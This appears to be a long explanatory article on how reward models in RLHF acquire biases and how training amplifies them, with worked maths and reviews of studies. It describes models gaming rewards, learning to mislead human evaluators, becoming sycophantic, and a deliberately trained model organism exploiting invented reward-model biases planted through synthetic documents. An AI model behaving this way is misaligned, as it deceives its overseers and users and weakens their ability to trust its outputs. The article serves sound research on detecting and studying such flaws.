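Their main experiment, on ordinary text classifiers, shows why that step is necessary. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The training data contained ten strong surface patterns, such as negative words in the second sentence of contradictory pairs. The researchers edited each pattern out of sample sentences while keeping the meaning, and measured how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns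 and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. Neither relied on the pattern most strongly associated with a label, as measured by odds ratio. A correlation in the data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but whether a model learns it also depends on other factors.

### How the fit divides the credit

One of those things is how well the model can measure what people actually care about. Suppose answers with some useless feature win 60 percent of the pairs in which only one answer has it. A Bradley–Terry reward model that can see nothing else will give the feature a bonus b. Its loss is lowest when its predicted probability matches the observed share:

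1 / (1 + exp(−b)) = 0.6, so b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Answers with a useless feature can win 60 percent of their comparisons against answers without it if the feature tends to appear in better answers. Suppose the answer with the feature is the better one in 70 percent of these pairs, and people choose the better answer 75 percent of the time, whichever one has the feature. The answer with the feature then wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60 of the pairs.

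Now let the reward model also see which answer is better, and let a be the bonus for being the better one. The answer with the feature wins 75 percent of the time when it is better and 25 percent when it is worse, which gives two equations:

b + a = ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

b − a = ln(0.25 / 0.75) ≈ −1.10

Adding them gives b = 0. The feature loses its whole bonus, because the model no longer needs it as a clue to quality.

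Real reward models can't measure quality that well. Suppose the model's estimate of which answer is better is right only 80 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the feature. When the estimate favours the answer with the feature, that answer is better in 90 percent of cases and wins 70 percent of the time. When the estimate favours the other answer, the answer with the feature is better in 37 percent of cases and wins 43 percent of the time. The equations become b + a ≈ 0.85 and b − a ≈ −0.26, so b is about 0.30. Other levels of accuracy give the following results.

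| How often the model's reading of quality is right | Bonus for the useless feature |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 |

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so a million more of the same kind would only estimate the bonus of 0.30 more precisely, not shrink it. The bonus makes the reward model's predictions more accurate on answers like those in its training data. It does harm when the feature is no longer linked to quality, for instance when a policy adds the feature to answers without improving them. If the answer with the feature had been the better one in only half the training pairs, the bonus would be zero, however poorly the model measured quality.

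In the extreme case, two features, such as headings and bulleted lists, always appear together. A joint bonus of 0.41 could then come entirely from the headings, entirely from the lists, or from a bonus of 1.41 for headings and a penalty of 1 for lists. All three versions fit the pairs equally well, but they would score an answer with lists and no headings very differently.

*Reward Bias Substitution* states that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and that a useless feature can look the same as one that matters. It calls a feature spurious if the true reward no longer depends on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the set of answers examined, so length can be informative in one set and spurious in another.

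The mathematics shows that such errors can arise from honest data, but it doesn't show how much of any measured bias arises this way. One earlier result fits this explanation well. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, the only model that rewarded padding was also the one that couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length. But the five models also differ in age, size and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

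### Values inherited from the base model

When preference pairs don't show which feature of an answer made people prefer it, the model that training starts from can determine which feature the reward model learns to reward. Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers used 54 versions of a question asking for the best or worst thing in the world in one word.

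Researchers scored the replies with word lists that psychologists had validated for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". When asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with the words. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3, respectively.

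The ten models come from several developers and vary in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the base model's effect. The researchers therefore measured the probability that two of the base models assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as replies. The same split appeared in both the instruction-trained and raw versions, so it predates any training on preferences.

They also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. In theory, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward / β). Turning this round gives the reward that would change one language model into another:

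reward = β × log(probability under the second model / probability under the first) + a constant for the prompt

This ratio can be enormous for junk text that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a piece of formatting code, lowest for "Love". The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every one.

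The best evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They built these from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. The pairs came from a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs and from samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training as they moved towards each other, and then stayed the same. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The shared training data evidently narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

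Training on more data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, but narrowing it substantially took about 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and still differed from the others at the largest amount of data. The researchers also examined another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, and found that the two still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

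Neither "freedom" nor "love" can be called the right answer, but two reward models fitted to the same choices are meant to represent the same people's preferences, so where their rankings conflict, at least one misrepresents those people. Because the runs differed only in the base model, they are strong evidence that reward models inherit such differences from their base models. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, though earlier work found similar patterns in replies of several tokens. It also doesn't show that reward models inherit their treatment of length or doubt. The penalty for hedging appeared in models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa, so a peculiarity of one base model can't fully explain it.

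### Answers unlike the training pairs

A preference pair teaches a reward model about a feature only if the two answers differ in it. Movva and colleagues found that which features differ depends heavily on how the answers are produced. Raters for two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, received the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model that had to write four replies with diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A reward model fitted only to PRISM would have little evidence about which of those options people prefer.

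If no pair of training answers differs in a feature, the feature's bonus has no effect on the loss, so training would not correct it whether it was 2 or −2. A neural network's score for an unfamiliar answer still depends on how the answer's internal representation resembles those of answers that training covered, and that resemblance may have nothing to do with what people like.

*Reward Bias Substitution* measures how much a reward model relies on each feature by finding the weighted sum of features that best approximates its scores. The weights generally change with the set of answers being scored, even if the reward model stays the same. A reward model can therefore appear not to rely on a feature in the answers researchers checked, yet still respond to it in others, including those a policy writes after training. This is a reason for caution about unfamiliar answers, but it doesn't show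 that rarity causes any particular bias.

Triple spacing may be such a case, though this is conjecture. If triple spaces were as absent from Skywork's preference pairs as from the ordinary answers Wang and colleagues checked, raters could never have rejected them, and the higher score the reward model gives them would be an accident of how it represents unusual text. Such accidents should lower some scores and raise others, and the same reward model did give lower scores to misspellings and repeated words. The search kept whatever scored highest, so it would have collected the errors that raised scores.

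The bonus could also have come from the data. Wide spacing might resemble the layout of plain-text tables or verse in answers that raters liked for other reasons, which would make this another case of misplaced credit. Counting triple spaces in the Skywork pairs would help decide between these explanations. If there are almost none, researchers could train several base models into reward models on the same pairs and see whether the bonus changes with the base model.

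## How training turns a small scoring error into a habit

A reward model may score answers with a useless feature only slightly higher, as with the bonus of 0.41 in the worked example above. Training with that bonus can still raise the share of answers that contain the feature from 1% to more than a third.

### How a bonus multiplies the odds

The best policy under the RLHF objective, as described above, weights each of the reference model's answers by exp(reward / β). To find how often that policy uses a feature, add up the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt that have it, and divide by the total for the answers that don't. This gives the odds of the feature:

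new odds = old odds × (average of exp(reward / β) with the feature) / (average of exp(reward / β) without it)

Both averages run over the reference model's own answers. Suppose the reward is the sum of a bonus w for having the feature and a remainder that covers everything else, and that the remainder has the same distribution in both groups. The remainder then cancels:

new odds = old odds × exp(w / β)

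If 1 percent of the reference model's answers have the feature, the old odds are 1 to 99. With w = 0.41 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4.1), or about 60. The new odds are 60 to 99, so about 38 percent of answers have the feature. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is only 2.3, and about 2 percent of answers have it.

The table gives the new rate for a bonus of 0.41 and several starting rates.

| Starting rate | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
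|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 46% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 7.3% | 38% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.77% | 5.7% | 78% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002% | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.36% |

A penalty makes a behavior rarer in the same way. If a reward model subtracted 0.41 from the score of every answer that admits doubt, and the reference model admitted doubt in 30 percent of its answers, the best policy at β = 0.1 would admit doubt in 0.7 percent.

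Only the ratio of w to β matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can still produce different policies. A developer's choice of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### What the formula takes for granted

In practice, the rest of the reward is rarely independent of the feature. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general case for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Agreement becomes more common if the average of exp(reward / β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When β is large, this is roughly a comparison of the two average rewards. When β is small, the highest rewards dominate the averages, so a few of them can reverse the result.

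For example, suppose all correcting answers have the same score. Agreeing answers score one point lower than that, except for one in a thousand, which scores one point higher. At β = 0.5, training cuts the odds of agreement to about a seventh. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 22, almost entirely because of the one in a thousand that scores higher.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. The table holds if the feature appears in 1 percent of the answers to every prompt. If it instead appears in every answer to 1 percent of the prompts and in no answer to the rest, training doesn't change its rate, because no prompt has answers both with and without it. Shapira and colleagues express this as a factor of p(1 − p) in the size of the change, where p is the feature's starting rate for the prompt. If a reference model reliably gets a fact right and almost never agrees with a user who gets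 it wrong, p is close to 0 and training changes that rate little.

The least realistic assumption is that training reaches the best policy. If the scores of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at β = 0.1 has an average score ten standard deviations higher. The reference model would practically never write an answer that scores so high. Real training runs stop well short of the best policy, so the table probably overstates how far a feature would spread.

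*Reward Bias Substitution* suggests that the difference between theory and practice can be large. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against Skywork-V2-8B for 600 steps at β = 0.02, where even a reward bonus of 0.1 would in theory multiply a feature's odds by about 150. When they left the reward unmodified, the policy's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level, even though Skywork-V2-8B penalises hedging. The policy may have sounded confident to begin with, leaving little room to change.

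The direction of a change is easier to predict than its size. Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each one, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

A different model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more candidates made agreement more common on prompts where the first test had favoured it, and rarer on the others. This result was partly guaranteed because a reward model chose the answers, but it shows that a scoring gap measured on answers written for the test can carry over to another model's ordinary answers.

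### Choosing the best of n answers

Keeping the highest-scoring of n sampled answers is called best-of-n selection. It requires no training, so a developer can apply it to a finished model. It also favours whatever the reward model overrates, but within a fixed limit. If an answer scores higher than a fraction U of the reference model's answers to the same prompt, selection multiplies its probability by:

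n × U^(n − 1)

Selecting one answer from n can make a feature at most n times as common. A feature that appears in 1 percent of answers can appear in at most 15 percent of selected answers when n is 16, because that is the chance that at least one of the 16 has it.

The actual increase is usually much smaller. Suppose again that the rest of the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. When n is 16, a bonus of 0.41 then raises the feature's frequency from 1 percent to only about 1.9 percent, since most answers win for other reasons. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a bonus matters less when the other differences between answers are large, whereas the spread of those differences cancels out in the formula for the best policy.

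### Features that never get started

The formula treats every possible answer as available, but reinforcement learning can reward only the answers the policy writes. Suppose a training run uses 31,000 prompts, as InstructGPT's did, and the policy writes eight answers to each. If a feature appears in one answer in a million, there is a 78 percent chance that it never appears during the run. The policy then gets no reward for it, no matter how large the bonus is.

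Triple spaces could be such a feature. Wang and colleagues found none in the ordinary answers they checked, so a policy trained against Skywork-V2-8B might never produce them and receive the higher score. The same would be true of a film recommendation at the end of an answer about Python, even if a real reward model overrated it. These are inferences from the arithmetic, and only a training run could confirm them.

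A policy can still start producing a rare feature in other ways. It may learn to imitate texts that contain the feature, or a more common, rewarded feature may lead to it, as double spaces might lead to triple ones. A policy trained on text about the bias could also produce the feature deliberately.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a single case in which a learned reward model mistakenly came to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy then apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed.

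### When the score rises and quality falls

Measuring how quality changes as training continues would require people to judge answers at many points in many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred.

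The researchers then fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They optimised policies against each small model, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Two formulas describe the gold score. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose own score counts as zero:

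best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

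Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000. In a demanding test, the formula then correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000. For best-of-n, the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and led to better gold scores. More preference pairs also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance. Policy size made less difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence.

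Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement-learning runs without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When they added one, it didn't improve the gold score at a given amount of drift. It only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the small reward model don't explain why quality falls. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers that score one point higher will then raise the gold score by half a point on average. The other half point is noise, which makes optimisation less efficient but never lowers quality.

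Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training pairs. If longer answers were always better in those pairs, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. If the feature that earns the bonus of 0.41 is harmless and independent of quality, the policy acquires a pointless habit without otherwise getting worse. Quality falls if the feature does harm, or if the policy gives up something useful to produce it.

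With an imperfect reward model, answer quality therefore doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing by its scores can't make the answers worse. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select answers without further training. In that analysis, quality could improve steadily, fall immediately, or fall and then improve, depending on the reward model's errors.

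The main limitation of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that it uses a large reward model, the gold model, in place of a person. Their curves show how far a small reward model departs from the gold model, but not the errors the two share or the cases in which human raters choose an answer that only looks good.

### Later measurements

The same pattern has since appeared in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

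*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run on medical questions with rewards based on rubrics. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score used for training climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as:

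√(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model, and K is how far the policy may diverge from the reference model. If K is much smaller than log M, the policy misses some of the available improvement, but if K is much larger, it risks exploiting errors. More data helps slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the limit by only about 41 percent.

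To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

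Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so their results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting the reference model's answers by exp(reward / β) instead of training a policy. Reweighting can't produce the unfamiliar answers that Gao and colleagues blame for the fall in quality.

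### Whether RLHF taught models to mislead people

A score can also rise because the policy is learning to make wrong answers convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where they trained models to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems. According to the paper, RLHF made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, and this was an unintended result of ordinary training.

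Wang and colleagues suggest that errors like Skywork-V2-8B's bonus of 2.52 for invented details may be part of the explanation. Even at β = 0.5, a bonus that large would in theory raise the share of answers with such details from 1 percent to about 61 percent. But Wang and colleagues studied a different reward model and different questions, and they describe the connection as speculation.

In 2026, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which challenged the finding. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original, but the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 percent of the questions.

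They traced this to the code, which cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true.

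The critics then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step. After these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only one of the original settings, the story questions with a general-purpose reward model.

The critics conclude that the missing text caused all the reward hacking in this setting, but their control run doesn't support that. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking didn't return. So the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered. They didn't test these two changes separately because of computing costs.

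Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was intentional, since human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other aids, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. The critics also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming models or repeat the study with human evaluators.

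The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but they argue that an experiment in which honesty was barely possible is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. A full replication with human evaluators would be the most useful next step.

### Two habits in ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

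OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The odds formula shows how changing the weights on the reward signals could do this. In an invented example, the main signal lowers an agreeable answer's score by 0.3 and the user ratings raise it by 0.5. At β = 0.1, training on the main signal alone divides the odds of an agreeable answer by about 20. If developers average the two signals equally, the net bonus is 0.1, and training multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

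OpenAI doesn't say whether a learned reward model produced either signal. An answer written during training has no user ratings, so something probably had to predict them, and a learned reward model is the obvious candidate. Such a model might have predicted the ratings correctly, since the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update partly for that reason, although some of its expert testers had said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. The mistake may therefore have been to treat users' immediate approval as a measure of good answers.

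The second habit was mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 mentioned these creatures especially often when users had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

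OpenAI attributes the habit to a reward it used in training to encourage the Nerdy personality. It compared the scores this reward gave to different answers to the same problems. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher. The answers didn't differ only in those words, so the ones with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. But the result fits well with where the habit was concentrated.

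It's unclear whether this was an error in a learned reward model, because OpenAI doesn't say how it computed the reward. The reward could have come from a model trained on people's choices, or from a language model following written instructions about the personality.

Mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when the instructions were present. The odds formula doesn't predict this spread because it treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same network for every prompt, so a change that raises the reward on some prompts can alter its answers to others.

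OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers sometimes reuse answers written during reinforcement learning as examples for the model to imitate in a later stage of training. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round starts with a higher rate of goblin mentions. In the odds formula, three rounds that each multiply the odds by 5 would multiply them by 125, enough to raise a habit's frequency from one answer in 10,000 to about one in 80.

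OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

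## Training a model to exploit a list of invented biases

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic used their list of 52 invented errors to plant odd habits in a model, so they knew from the start where the habits came from. OpenAI, by contrast, had to work out the origin of ChatGPT's goblins after the habit had already spread. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study. The Anthropic researchers made theirs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to give teams of investigators something to diagnose.

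Real errors would have suited that purpose less well. Chatbots already tend to write long, confident and agreeable answers, so a padded answer from the finished model could have come from its ordinary training. An invented bias, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, is easier to trace because few chatbots do this unless trained to.

### What the list contains

Each of the 52 entries describes something that reward models supposedly reward or penalise, usually in a narrow setting. One is a preference for Python variable names such as maxPrice, although Python programmers conventionally write max_price. Other entries about code describe penalties for functions and for nullable types, which allow a variable to be empty. Nine entries apply only to answers in a particular human language, such as Spanish. The supposed penalties for loanwords and formal language are probably among these nine.

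The entries on everyday topics are easier to spot in a conversation. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, answers about sport that ask for the user's favourite teams, and mentions of countries followed by the population in brackets. Unnecessary decimal places supposedly raise the score too. A model trained on the list told a user that July has 31.0 days and that every 1.0 step brought them closer to their goals.

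Some of the biases would be dangerous in a real product, such as one that penalizes health answers for encouraging the user to see a doctor. To test it, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their question-writing model examples like a user who has been vomiting blood for two days and wants home remedies.

That penalty is one of about a dozen entries that a model can exploit by leaving something out. Others penalise scientific names for plants, mentions of climate change and advice to stretch. An ordinary answer that calls a plant a rose without mentioning *Rosa* may therefore count as exploiting a bias, even if the model that wrote it has never encountered the list.

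Under the rule about films, an answer that mentions a movie should end by recommending similar ones, even if the user didn't ask for them. The rule applies to an answer about who directed *Casablanca*, but normally not to one about onion soup.

Marks and colleagues rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases, including the film rule. They held back the other five to test whether the model had learned a general aim. Direct training is therefore enough to explain why a model follows the film rule.

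### Half a million documents about a study that never took place

In the first stage of training, Marks and colleagues taught the model the list using 522,670 synthetic documents, including imitation blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. The documents all shared a fictional story in which researchers at Oxford had discovered the 52 biases. In the version the trained models repeat, the study came out in December 2024 and its lead author was Thompson.

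The model learned from these documents by predicting the next word, as a raw language model does with ordinary text. At this stage nobody gave it questions or scored its replies. Marks and colleagues put a fixed tag at the start of each document so that the model would not write about reward-model biases whenever it generated text from an empty prompt.

To check what the model had learned, they measured the probability it gave to the correct answers on a knowledge test about the biases. The average rose from 42 percent before training on the documents to 90 percent afterward. The 42 percent reflects guesswork, since the model could not have known the findings of an invented study.

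After training on the documents, the model could identify what reward models supposedly score highly, but by default its behaviour hardly changed. Marks and colleagues measured its bias exploitation rate, the share of answers that exploit a bias out of those where it could have been exploited. For the train biases, the rate was 23 percent in the original model and 21 percent after training on the documents.

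Training on documents alone can change a model's behaviour in other settings too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to plant 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or self-promotion, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one behaviour per copy. For each behaviour, they generated 40,000 documents reporting evaluations in which a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 had shown it. After training on these documents, Llama showed the behaviour when told in its instructions that it was PRISM-4, without having been rewarded for it.

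The difference may come from what the documents described. The *AuditBench* documents described how the assistant the model was playing behaves, so the model only had to play that role. The Oxford documents mostly described graders, and a model needs some reason to act on that information. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different models and *AuditBench* planted one behaviour at a time instead of 52.

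The Oxford documents listed errors, and some also discussed AI systems that aim to please reward models. The model had therefore seen descriptions of the disposition that the researchers wanted it to acquire, and didn't have to come up with the idea of exploiting the biases by itself.

### Turning knowledge into examples

The second stage used the model's new knowledge to produce training examples. Marks and colleagues told the document-trained model to maximise its reward and let it plan before answering, so that it could work out which of the supposed biases fitted the question. They then removed the plans, kept 74,177 of the answers, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. This trained it to write the quirks without first reasoning about reward models.

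This stage also produces behavior that reinforcement learning can reward. An untrained model might never put chocolate in a sushi recipe, but a model that has learned about the supposed bias can do so when asked. After enough training on its own requested answers, it also does so unprompted.

Fine-tuning raised the exploitation rate for the train biases from 21 to 33 percent, the largest increase of any stage.

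### Paying for quirks

The third stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Instead of using a reward model, Marks and colleagues gave the policy a simulated reward for each train bias it exploited.

The researchers note that they could not use a real reward model because real ones penalise answers that show the invented biases, so training against one would have pushed the policy away from the film recommendations and the chocolate. They instead built a reward to match the biases they had invented, and the policy learned to satisfy it.

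Marks and colleagues report that longer training made the answers incoherent, so they stopped early. One likely reason is that rewarding quirks does little to keep an answer readable as the policy adds more of them. The decline resembles the loss of quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

The table follows the average exploitation rate for the train biases through the three stages.

| Point in training | What the model had just learned from | Exploitation rate for train biases |
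|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary training | 23% |
| After the documents | 522,670 synthetic documents | 21% |
| After fine-tuning | 74,177 of its own answers, without the planning | 33% |
| After reinforcement learning | 100 steps with the simulated reward | 37% |

Reinforcement learning raised the exploitation rate by only four percentage points, a quarter of the total rise after the document stage. At the end, the model still did not exploit a bias in nearly two thirds of the cases where it could have. Its odds of exploiting an available bias had slightly more than doubled since the document stage.

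The entries that reward leaving something out probably explain much of the 23 percent starting rate, which looks high for invented biases. A model that always satisfied 12 such entries and never satisfied the other 40 would average 12/52, or about 23 percent. The close match is a coincidence, because no real model follows this pattern exactly. Ordinary chatbots often recommend seeing a doctor, for example, and so fail to exploit the entry that rewards omitting that advice. They also exploit some of the other 40 entries by accident. One of these favours presenting contrasts as lists that compare the two sides, which many chatbots do anyway.

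The final 37 percent is an average, and it doesn't mean that the model exploited each bias about a third of the time. If it had exploited 10 of the 47 train biases every time and the other 37 in a fifth of cases, the average would also be 37 percent:

(10 × 100% + 37 × 20%) / 47 ≈ 37%

The model probably followed some entries on the list much more often than others, since adding a sentence to the end of an answer is easier than consistently naming every variable in a program against the usual convention. We therefore can't tell from the 37 percent average how often the finished model recommended films. The average also includes answers that would have satisfied an entry without any training, so the rise from 23 percent is a better measure of the experiment's effect.

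### The same list on an open model

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders could not examine the model organism. Sheshadri and colleagues published their Llama version and its training data in December 2025. They reused Anthropic's documents but left off the tag. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning for the stages after document training, because reinforcement learning needs complex software with limited open-source support.

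The researchers had the document-trained model write the answers for the preference pairs that DPO needs. The model wrote six answers to each prompt, using prompts taken from a public collection of chat conversations. For four of the answers, its instructions described it as a model in RLHF whose goal was the highest possible reward. The researchers also wrote the first lines of its plan for these four, and those lines committed it to exploiting the biases from the Oxford study. The model wrote the other two answers without these instructions or opening lines.

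A language model then judged each answer twice, once to list the biases that could have applied and once to list those that the answer showed. The reward was a simple count:

reward = number of biases that were both applicable and applied

From the six answers to each prompt, the researchers paired the two highest-scoring, as the preferred answers, with the two lowest-scoring, as the rejected ones. No person was involved in choosing them. The resulting dataset has about 63,300 rows, according to its listing under the account auditing-agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

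DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how far training has changed an answer's probability:

implied score = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so every answer has an implied score of zero and the formula gives the two answers in each pair even odds. Training then raises the implied score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, a lead of one point requires the preferred answer to become about 22,000 times as probable relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens long, making each token about 5 percent more probable is enough.

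An answer with five quirks is probably longer than one with none, and it may contain more irrelevant material. The pairs could therefore have taught Llama to add material in general as well as to follow particular entries on the list. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report testing this.

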